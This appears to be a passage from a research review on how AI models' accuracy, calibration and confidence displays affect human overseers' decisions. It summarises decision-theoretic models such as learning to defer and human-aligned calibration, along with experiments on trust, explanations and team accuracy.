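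They also varied the penalty and the person's accuracy, but report these results only as expected utility. For the linear classifier on hospital deaths, the gain from retraining fell from 0.066 at β = 1 to zero at β = 5. Model W's advantage over S grows over that range of penalties, but W gives 60% of its answers with 98% confidence. A real classifier may have few answers that clear a threshold above 90%.

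### A formula for team accuracy

Li and Steyvers start from a different kind of overseer, who always has their own answer and chooses between it and the model's. Neither option carries a penalty, and the overseer aims to be right as often as possible. Their formula predicts the team's accuracy from the person's chance of being right (c), the model's accuracy (θ) and how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones (d).

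To define d, they put confidence on a log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). They assume that the confidences of right answers form a bell curve on this scale and those of wrong answers form another one of the same width, centred lower. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is d. It is related to the AUC by

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

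Let x be the model's confidence, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with this confidence is right are

logit(θ) + d·x

The person should switch to the model's answer when its chance of being right reaches c. Setting the expression equal to logit(c) gives the switching point:

x* = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d

The curve for right answers has its centre at d/2, so the share of them below the switching point is Φ(r), with r = x* − d/2. The curve for wrong answers has its centre at −d/2, so the corresponding share is Φ(r + d). The person keeps their own answer in those cases and is right with probability c. Above the switching point, the team is right whenever the model is. Adding the two parts gives

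Team accuracy = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

For a person who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives the following results for two models.

| Model accuracy | AUC | Person keeps own answer | Model right when followed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.76 | 28.6% of cases | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 45.5% of cases | 95.9% | 77.3% |

The weaker model is no more accurate than the person, yet the team does almost seven percentage points better with it. A model with 66% accuracy would need an AUC of about 0.92 to match the weaker model. Li and Steyvers call this reversal an inversion scenario and also found one in an experiment with human participants.

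If the person is at chance on a question with many possible answers, the more accurate model always gives better results. Li and Steyvers illustrate this with a person who is right 1% of the time. This person's answers rarely help when the model is unsure, so the team is almost exactly as accurate as the model, whatever its AUC. But a person guessing between two options is right half the time. With c = 0.5, the formula still gives higher team accuracy with the weaker model, at 75% compared with 69%.

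The same reasoning applies to S and W, though their confidence doesn't follow bell curves. A person who is right 55% of the time should always follow S, for 90% accuracy. With W, the person would follow the confident answers and use their own judgement for the rest, which gives 0.588 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 80.8% accuracy. W is better only if the person's own accuracy is above 78%. For example, a person who is right 90% of the time would reach 94.8% with W but stay at 90% with S.

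Calibration doesn't appear in the formula, which assumes that the person already knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and can correct for any bias. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the overseer takes the AI's confidence at face value, so miscalibration can lead to worse decisions. How much calibration helps in practice therefore depends on how well people correct for bias themselves.

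The formula also assumes that the person is right equally often whether the model is right or wrong. This assumption often fails when people and models find the same cases hard. A longer version of the formula allows the person's confidence to vary between cases and still produces inversions, but it makes the same assumption.

### Learning to defer

An overseer can also let software choose who decides. In 1970 C. K. Chow studied systems that can decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and passing a case on carries a fixed loss of c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c.

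Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed cost with the expert's actual errors. Their system has a classifier and a rejector, which assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert. To minimize errors, the rejector should choose the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This is Bansal and colleagues' threshold without a checking cost, except that the expert's accuracy can differ from case to case. Training such a system requires a record of the expert's past decisions. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) studies how to add a rejector to an already trained classifier, which would suit an overseer who cannot retrain the model.

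Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the best classifier to pair with an expert performs poorly overall. The cases fall into two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, but no straight line can separate its two classes. A straight line works well for the smaller group. A linear classifier fit to all the cases will probably do badly on both groups. A linear classifier fit only to the smaller group, with a rejector that sends the larger group to the expert, achieves the lowest possible error.

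The sacrifice in accuracy is necessary only because the classifier is too simple for the whole task. Mozannar and Sontag prove that if the classifier can take any form, the best one to combine with an expert is also the most accurate one on its own. Bansal and colleagues' argument has the same limit, since a more capable model may be able to improve where the overseer relies on it without getting worse elsewhere.

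However, a more capable model doesn't always remove the trade-off, because the person may choose when to use it based on facts the model can't see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who hand over a task without reviewing the result. The person knows what kind of case it is and delegates if the machine is better on average for that kind.

Suppose the right price limit for a flight is $300 for a business trip and either $100 or $200 for a personal trip, depending on the market. Only the user knows the purpose of the trip, and only the booking agent knows the state of the market. If all combinations are equally common, the agent with the smallest squared error over all trips would set limits of $200 and $250. The user would never delegate to it, because they already know the limit for business trips and would do better on personal trips by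 always choosing $150. An agent with limits of $100 and $200 has twice the squared error, but the user can get every limit exactly right by delegating personal trips to it and booking business trips alone.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can outperform the best standalone machine by an unbounded amount. Finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, though they give efficient methods for several types of problem. A developer can also retrain the machine repeatedly on the cases that people actually hand over. In their simulations, this often worked well but didn't always find the best delegate. Their model doesn't include confidence, because the person decides whether to hand over a case before seeing any answer.

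### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

An overseer with their own information must combine it with the model's confidence, and calibration doesn't guarantee that this will lead to good decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) explains why. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat each patient, and the model gives a 40% or 60% chance that the treatment will help. Before seeing the model's figure, the doctor already has low or high confidence that it will. The table shows the true chance that the treatment helps in four equally large groups of patients.

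| Doctor's own confidence | Model states 40% | Model states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% |
| High | 70% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because each column's average matches the model's figure. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the treatment helps 45% of patients when that confidence is low and 55% when it is high. But when the model's figure and the doctor's confidence are both high, the treatment usually fails. This could happen if the same misleading sign on a scan raises both.

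The best policy is to treat only the groups with a 70% or 80% chance, which is the right decision for 75% of patients. A sensible doctor is unlikely to discover it, because if she feels confident and treats patients when the model states 40%, she will surely treat them when it states 60%. Under that constraint, she can make the right decision for at most 70% of patients. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases can arise even if the model's confidence is the exact probability given all the information it has.

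They propose a further requirement, human-alignment, under which an outcome must be at least as common when the person and the model are both more confident of it as when both are less confident. If this holds, some optimal policy is also sensible, meaning that higher confidence never makes the person less willing to act. If it holds only approximately, the loss is small, and it is at most 2.5 times the permitted misalignment when the payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

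One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would output 10% or 80% when the doctor's confidence is low and 70% or 40% when it is high. The doctor could then treat every patient whose prediction is above 50% and reach the full 75%. The software must collect the doctor's confidence before showing the model's, and the developer needs enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

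The evidence that alignment helps real people is still modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognizing cities in photographs and sarcasm in online comments. Advice from a model improved people's predictions on all four, but people with advice outperformed the model alone only on the city task, which also had the best alignment. The tasks can differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

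*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment that varied alignment directly. In a card game, 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could revise their guess. The researchers biased which cards players saw to make the players' own confidence more or less aligned with the AI's.

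When players' first guess wasn't the best one, those in the better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it. Those groups also saw different cards, which could explain some of the difference. In a cleaner comparison, players who saw the same kind of cards as the worst aligned group, but with multicalibrated confidence from the AI, chose the best colour only about two percentage points more often than that group.

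Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, a person needs only one threshold for the model's confidence at each level of their own confidence. With three levels of human confidence and 100 of model confidence, the person learns three thresholds instead of a separate rule for each of 300 combinations. The result assumes that the person eventually learns the true outcome of every case.

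### Calibration doesn't settle disagreements

Even if a doctor and a model are both calibrated, following whichever is more confident can be less accurate than always following either one. This follows from a theorem in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024), which covers yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a decision. The paper calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate participant. It proves that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same participant, unless another one is completely certain.

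Two clinics with 100 patients each show the difficulty. In both, the doctor and the model each put the chance of a disease at either 80% or 30%.

| Doctor | Model | Patients | With the disease, clinic A | With the disease, clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 30% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 15 | 5 |

The doctor and the model are perfectly calibrated in both clinics, and each diagnoses 75% of patients correctly. An estimate of 80% is further from an even chance than one of 30%, so following the more confident party means diagnosing the disease whenever they disagree. Averaging the two estimates has the same result. This raises accuracy to 85% in clinic B but lowers it to 65% in clinic A, which is worse than either party alone. Following the less confident party instead gives 85% in clinic A and 65% in clinic B. The stated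 probabilities don't show which clinic one is in.

One party's estimates may be calibrated over all patients but not among those for whom the other party disagrees. Deferring to that party is therefore not safe in every setting, even when it is 95% confident. Complete certainty is the exception, because a calibrated forecaster who says 100% is always right, even when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious errors.

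The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every setting, so it doesn't mean that a particular team will do badly. Teams can do better than their members if the members make independent errors, or if there is a record of how often each was right when they disagreed. Independence is hard to ensure between a person and a model, so a record of past disagreements is more practical. Learning to defer relies on this kind of data.

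Such a record could also help an overseer use Model W. Suppose the overseer glances at the 600 answers to which W assigns 98% confidence and finds 30 suspicious, including all 12 that are wrong. Only 60% of those 30 are right. With β = 9, checking them as well would raise the payoff from 0.68 to 0.785, if the glance doesn't itself lower the payoff. The overseer couldn't learn this from W's calibration, since 98% is correct for the 600 answers as a whole.

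### The limits of deferral

Private knowledge causes a different problem when software, called a rejector, assigns each decision to the person or the model. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector makes the best assignments only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. The more specialized the person's expertise, the finer the distinctions the rejector must make. At the extreme, it would have to capture so much of the person's knowledge that the person might no longer be needed.

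If the person's advantage comes from information that the system can't observe, no rejector can make the ideal choice every time. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about a certain kind of patient. A doctor knows half of these patients well, and she is right 95% of the time about them and 50% of the time about the others. If the rejector can't tell which patients she knows, it can use only her average of 72.5%, so it gives every case to the model and the team is right 80% of the time. If the doctor instead kept the patients she knows and left the rest to the model, the team would be right 87.5% of the time. More training data of the same kind wouldn't close that gap.

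Deferral also uses only one party's answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task in which the right answer depends on two facts, one visible to the model and the other to the expert. Even an ideal rule for choosing between their answers is sometimes wrong, but a system that uses both facts can always be right. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore consider it more natural to combine the two predictions when each party has a lot of information the other lacks.

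Better calibration doesn't always improve the result of combining a person's answer with a model's. One method multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by the probability that the person would have responded as they did if that answer were true. This assumes that the person and the model make independent errors. If both rely on the same evidence, the method counts that evidence twice, and the combined prediction is overconfident.

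Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether better calibration improves predictions that combine an image classifier's output with human judgments. They used 28,997 classifications of images by 145 people, and adjusted the classifier's confidence to make it more or less calibrated. The best calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. They then used photographs of skin lesions and a simulated expert who saw only the patient's age, sex and the position of the lesion. In this second test, the best calibrated classifier did produce the best combined predictions.

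## Experiments that vary a model's accuracy and confidence

Several experiments with human participants vary how accurate an AI assistant is, how confident it appears, or both. In most of them, people clearly respond to the assistant's confidence. It is less clear whether better calibration leads to better decisions, partly because researchers use "calibration" to mean different things.

### A less accurate assistant that helped more

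Li and Steyvers ran the most direct test, to check their formula for team accuracy. They recruited 110 paid participants in the United States through the website Prolific. On each of 100 trials, participants watched dots of four colours move down a screen for three seconds, chose the colour they thought was most common, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The most common colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. Participants then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They learned the right answer at the end of each trial.

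Each person worked with one of five assistants. The researchers had set each assistant's accuracy and discrimination in advance. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets.

| Assistant | Its accuracy | Its AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 0.50 | 57% (11) | 67% (6) | 10 |
| B | 66% | 0.76 | 55% (12) | 69% (9) | 14 |
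| C | 66% | 0.89 | 53% (14) | 73% (7) | 20 |
| D | 66% | 0.99 | 53% (13) | 78% (10) | 25 |
| E | 55% | 0.99 | 57% (13) | 78% (7) | 21 |

Assistant E was right 11 percentage points less often than A, B and C, but its users gave more accurate final answers. After adjusting for whether each first answer was right, Li and Steyvers found that the odds of a right final answer were 0.49 times as high with A as with E, 0.56 times as high with B and 0.74 times as high with C. All three differences were statistically significant.

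E's confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.99. Someone who followed only the right answers, and was right 57% of the time on the rest, would reach 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 81% accuracy. Participants reached 78%. The same calculation for D gives 84%, and people with D fell further short of that figure. Assistant A's confidence carried no information, and its users did about as well as they would have by copying every answer.

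The evidence is weakest for E's advantage over C. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and the five-point difference in final accuracy is a little over twice its standard error. E's group also started four points higher, so it gained only slightly more than C's group (21 points compared with 20). E's advantage over A and B is much larger.

E's discrimination was also exceptional, far above the average AUC of 0.82 that Grimbly measured in English. By Li and Steyvers' formula, an ideal user would reach only about 68% accuracy with an assistant that had E's accuracy and an AUC of 0.85, less than the 71% the same user could reach with B. The experiment shows that a weaker assistant can be more useful, but E needed nearly perfect discrimination to make up for being 11 points less accurate.

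The dot-counting task also differs from most oversight. Participants always did the task themselves before they saw any advice, so the assistant could not save them work the way Model W's confident answers do in Bansal and colleagues' decision model. The experiment also had no extra penalty for errors, and W needs that penalty to beat Model S.

Participants also got feedback after every trial, so within 100 trials they could learn which confidence levels to trust. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tests this kind of learning separately. A bank's review team may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

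### Confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect of confidence, which they attribute to calibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five answer choices each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles.

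After participants saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on the eight puzzles where the advice was "calibrated", in the study's terms, and by 2 points (0 to 4) on the seven where it was "miscalibrated". The AI expressed medium confidence on the other five puzzles.

The researchers labeled each answer separately. They called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Calibration is usually a property of many answers together. If three out of ten answers with 30% confidence are right, the confidence is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but the researchers' rule would count those three as miscalibrated.

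The experiment therefore tested something closer to discrimination than to calibration. In the "calibrated" set, every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, which is an AUC of 1. In the "miscalibrated" set the order was reversed, which is an AUC of 0. Model S would fall between the two, because it has the same confidence for every answer and so gives no information about which are right. The 18-point gap is the difference between perfectly ordered and fully reversed confidence, and it doesn't show how much an overseer would gain if a developer lowered a model's ECE.

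The two sets also can't have contained the same share of right advice, because each contained both right and wrong answers, and no such split of eight puzzles gives the same proportion as a split of seven. Fregosi and colleagues don't report how many answers were right in each set, which could matter a good deal. Suppose people start with 26% accuracy and adopt half of all advice, whatever its confidence. They would gain 18 points on a set with five right answers out of eight but only 8 points on a set with three out of seven, a 10-point difference unrelated to confidence.

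The sets also used different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that puzzle difficulty and learning may have affected the results.

Still, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the results for wrong advice fit the researchers' account. They measured automation bias as the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice to how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. An overseer is thus more likely to be misled by a model's high-confidence errors than by its low-confidence ones. But low confidence also led people to reject right advice.

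Participants also rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87, compared with 2.21 for the "calibrated" set and 2.09 for the "miscalibrated" set. Overseers who chose between models by impression would probably favour one that sounded sure over one whose confidence was informative.

### When exaggerated confidence helped

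Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, changed an AI's calibration without changing how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They found that people did better when the AI overstated its confidence.

The study used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants judged the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person described in census data had a high income. They marked their answer on a sliding scale, with certainty at either end and "unsure" in the middle. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could change their own. The "AI" answer was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. These averages had an expected calibration error of 0.074, so they were fairly well calibrated.

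The researchers used data from 246 participants to train a model of how people respond to advice. One part of it predicted whether a person would move the slider, and the other predicted how far. They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If the original confidence has log-odds A, the displayed confidence in the same answer is

1/(1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

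With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence. A higher β raises the minimum displayed confidence, which is 73% when β = 1. A higher α makes the displayed confidence rise faster with the original confidence. Neither changes the AI's recommended answers or the ranking of questions by confidence, so the AUC stays the same.

In the main experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited about 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. The exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task, according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with participants in the United Kingdom.

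| Task | People alone | The AI's advice | Gain from exaggeration, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | not tested |
| Census income | 70.1% | 78.1% | not tested |

The gain for both UK tasks together was 5.2 points. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

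The likely reason is that participants used the advice too little, even though it was better than their own answers on every task. Stanford HAI reports that people often changed their answers when the AI was 80 to 90% confident but tended to ignore it at 60 to 70%. Exaggerating the AI's confidence moved more of its advice into the range that people took seriously. Vodrahalli and colleagues call this a nudge, because people may not understand what a confidence of 70% implies.

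In one of their theoretical examples, an overconfident person is right only 64% of the time when they are 80% sure, and follows advice only if its confidence is more than 10 points above their own. They would ignore an AI that accurately reported 75% confidence. If the AI instead reported 91%, they would follow the same advice, and their accuracy would rise from 64% to 75%. But if the person really were right 80% of the time, the same exaggeration would lower their accuracy to 75%. Overstating confidence helps only if the people it persuades are less reliable than the model.

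A follow-up test on the paintings raises doubts about whether graded confidence was useful there. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to four displays, two of which showed the same confidence for every answer. One of these put the marker halfway between "unsure" and certainty, and the other put it close to certainty.

| Confidence displayed | People | Before advice | After advice | Gain in points |
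|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 10.2 |
| Exaggerated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 12.8 |
| Constant, moderate | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 16.6 |
| Constant, high | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 11.2 |

Constant confidence has an AUC of 0.5, like Model S's, yet both groups that saw it improved at least as much as the group that saw the original, informative confidence. The differences are small for groups of this size, and the group that saw constant, moderate confidence had more room to improve. When the researchers gave equal weight to every starting position on the slider, the group that saw the original display gained 19.0 points and the other three groups gained between 26.5 and 29.1.

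This fits the decision models. Someone who is right about 70% of the time should follow a 90% accurate adviser on nearly every question, so knowing which answers are doubtful helps little. Even with the exaggerated display, people's final answers were about seven percentage points less accurate than the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues warn that their methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They accept that exaggerated confidence can mislead users, and that the method needs an accurate model of how people behave. They didn't test experts, or tasks where people outperform the AI. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the AI's overconfidence. An overseer who did notice might start to discount all of its advice. Zou and colleagues told Stanford HAI that calibrated confidence would remain valuable for systems that act largely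 on their own.

The way a model's confidence is displayed can also help people after they stop using the model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a model's accuracy fixed and varied what participants saw of its confidence. Some saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident, others saw recalibrated ones, and others saw only its predictions. When participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the underconfident probabilities had become better calibrated. Their judgements had become less extreme, but they were no better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The best-calibrated display wasn't the most useful one here or in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, where overconfidence helped.

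### Words, numbers and explanations

Language models usually answer in sentences, which can make a doubtful answer sound certain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tests whether wording can correct this. People read a model's ordinary explanations in the first experiment and explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty in the second. The researchers then selected from the results the type of explanation that matched the model's internal confidence.

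When people saw the matching explanations, their confidence in the models' answers was much closer to how often those answers were right than in the first experiment. This held for all three language models. People's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, so its AUC was closer to that of the model's own confidence. It was still generally less well calibrated than the models' confidence. The results suggest that a developer can pass on much of a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones without showing people a number. But the results concern people's beliefs about the answers, and more accurate beliefs improve oversight only if people act on them.

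*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared how probabilities and explanations affected people's final answers. The researchers gave 100 university students ten difficult visual puzzles, in which one panel is missing from a pattern of shapes. Twenty students worked alone. The rest saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, an image marking the areas that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group.

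Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group given probabilities scored highest, but no form of support was significantly better than another. When the AI was wrong, students given probabilities still found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those given written explanations. The differences in this rate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and with only 20 people in each group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so differences between those two groups could reflect the system as well as the type of support.

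Software might have used the probabilities better than the students did. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the student's answer otherwise. This calculation reused the same students' answers, so it needs testing on new people.

The results were different for ten verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. The researchers randomly assigned 80 students to four types of support. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

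| Support | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations did significantly better than those given any other type of support, and they were the only group to outperform the AI alone. Probabilities did not help, and students who saw them would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

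Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options. On the LSAT questions, it frequently gave very high probabilities even to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to its errors, but students could check an explanation against the text of the question. The reason remains uncertain because the two studies also differed in the AI system, the task and the quality of the explanations. Their account suggests that a stronger model with uninformative confidence may still be easy to supervise if its reasoning is easy to check.

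Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation or a marked image. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation or image.

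### Experts who paid little attention to confidence

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers working on unfamiliar tasks. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people with expertise. In the two trivia tournaments they organised, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AI systems came from an open competition, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

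In one phase of the game, each team of human players agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of its two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The humans then chose a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which AI to follow would have been right only 77.6% of the time, so the humans and AIs together did better than either did alone.

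Confidence scores contributed little to this success and did not strongly predict whether a team would change its answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave. When teams revised an answer, they mostly relied on agreement between the two AIs or on their own knowledge. They relied on confidence scores in only about 2% of these decisions, and those decisions were right little more than half the time.

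Ignoring the scores may have been sensible, because when the humans and AIs disagreed, choosing an answer by the AIs' confidence worked hardly better than chance. Different people had built the systems, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one case, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how experts would treat a model whose confidence had proved reliable. It suggests that an overseer who uses several models needs their confidence on a common scale, which recalibration can provide.

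Agreement between the AIs partly took the place of confidence. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even when one AI was right. Agreement with a team's own answer could also mislead the team. In 31 cases, one AI repeated a team's initial wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the teams failed to switch in 64.5% of these cases.

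Gor and colleagues did not assign confidence scores at random, so they can't separate the scores' influence from that of other features. A more confident AI may also give better explanations or face easier questions.

### When the AI is the stronger partner

In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, people improved with advice but still performed worse than the AI that gave it. This is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

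The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The table compares human-AI teams with people alone and with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Experiments | Team against people alone | Team against the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| People stronger than the AI | not significant to the argument | +0.46 |
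| AI stronger than people | +0.74 | −0.54 |

The middle row has only one figure because people alone were the stronger partner in those cases. When the AI was the stronger partner, people did considerably better with it than alone, but the team did clearly worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

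These results don't show that overseers should choose weaker models. The loss of 0.54 is relative to a strong AI working alone, so a team can fall well short of its AI and still do better than it would with a weaker one. In the hotel and bird tasks, the AI was equally accurate and only the people's skill differed. Testing whether a weaker model would serve the same people better requires varying the model on one task, as Li and Steyvers did. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the AI can't work alone, so comparing the team with people alone is more relevant.

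The meta-analysis also found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to team performance. This is consistent with the experiments in which confidence mattered, because the researchers recorded only whether an experiment displayed confidence. Their average therefore mixes displays that separated right answers from wrong ones with displays that didn't. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis only partly explains why.

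*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later update, covers generative AI, which was rare in the earlier experiments. AI agents searched the literature, selected studies and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of the work. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

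People again gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. Teams also compared better with the stronger partner working alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such patterns as ideas for new experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

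## Experiments on whether people learn to correct a model's confidence

An overseer who works with the same model for months may notice that its confidence is too high. If only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence turn out to be right, the overseer can start to read 90% as 70%. Overseers who learn this well need a calibrated model less, so a stronger but miscalibrated one becomes more attractive. But they can't use this learning, or statistical recalibration, to tell which of Model S's answers to check.

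### Fifty trials with feedback

*Learning to Trust* reports the most direct test, with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was "right" half the time, and participants found out after each trial whether their judgement was correct.

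The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four patterns of AI confidence. The table shows the midpoint of the AI's confidence in its right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly in the first and last ten trials.

| Pattern | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
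| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and by the end they did as well as those who had the standard pattern. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end. People found the reversed pattern much harder, and in the last 20 trials 44% of that group still judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of each other group.

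To explain the learning, the researchers assume that people convert the AI's stated confidence into their own belief that it is right. On the log-odds scale, the conversion is a straight line:

log-odds of belief = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief at every confidence level, and w is sensitivity to confidence. If w is zero, the person ignores the AI's confidence, and if it is negative, the person treats high confidence as a warning. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus their belief. The change in w also depends on how far the stated confidence was from 50%.

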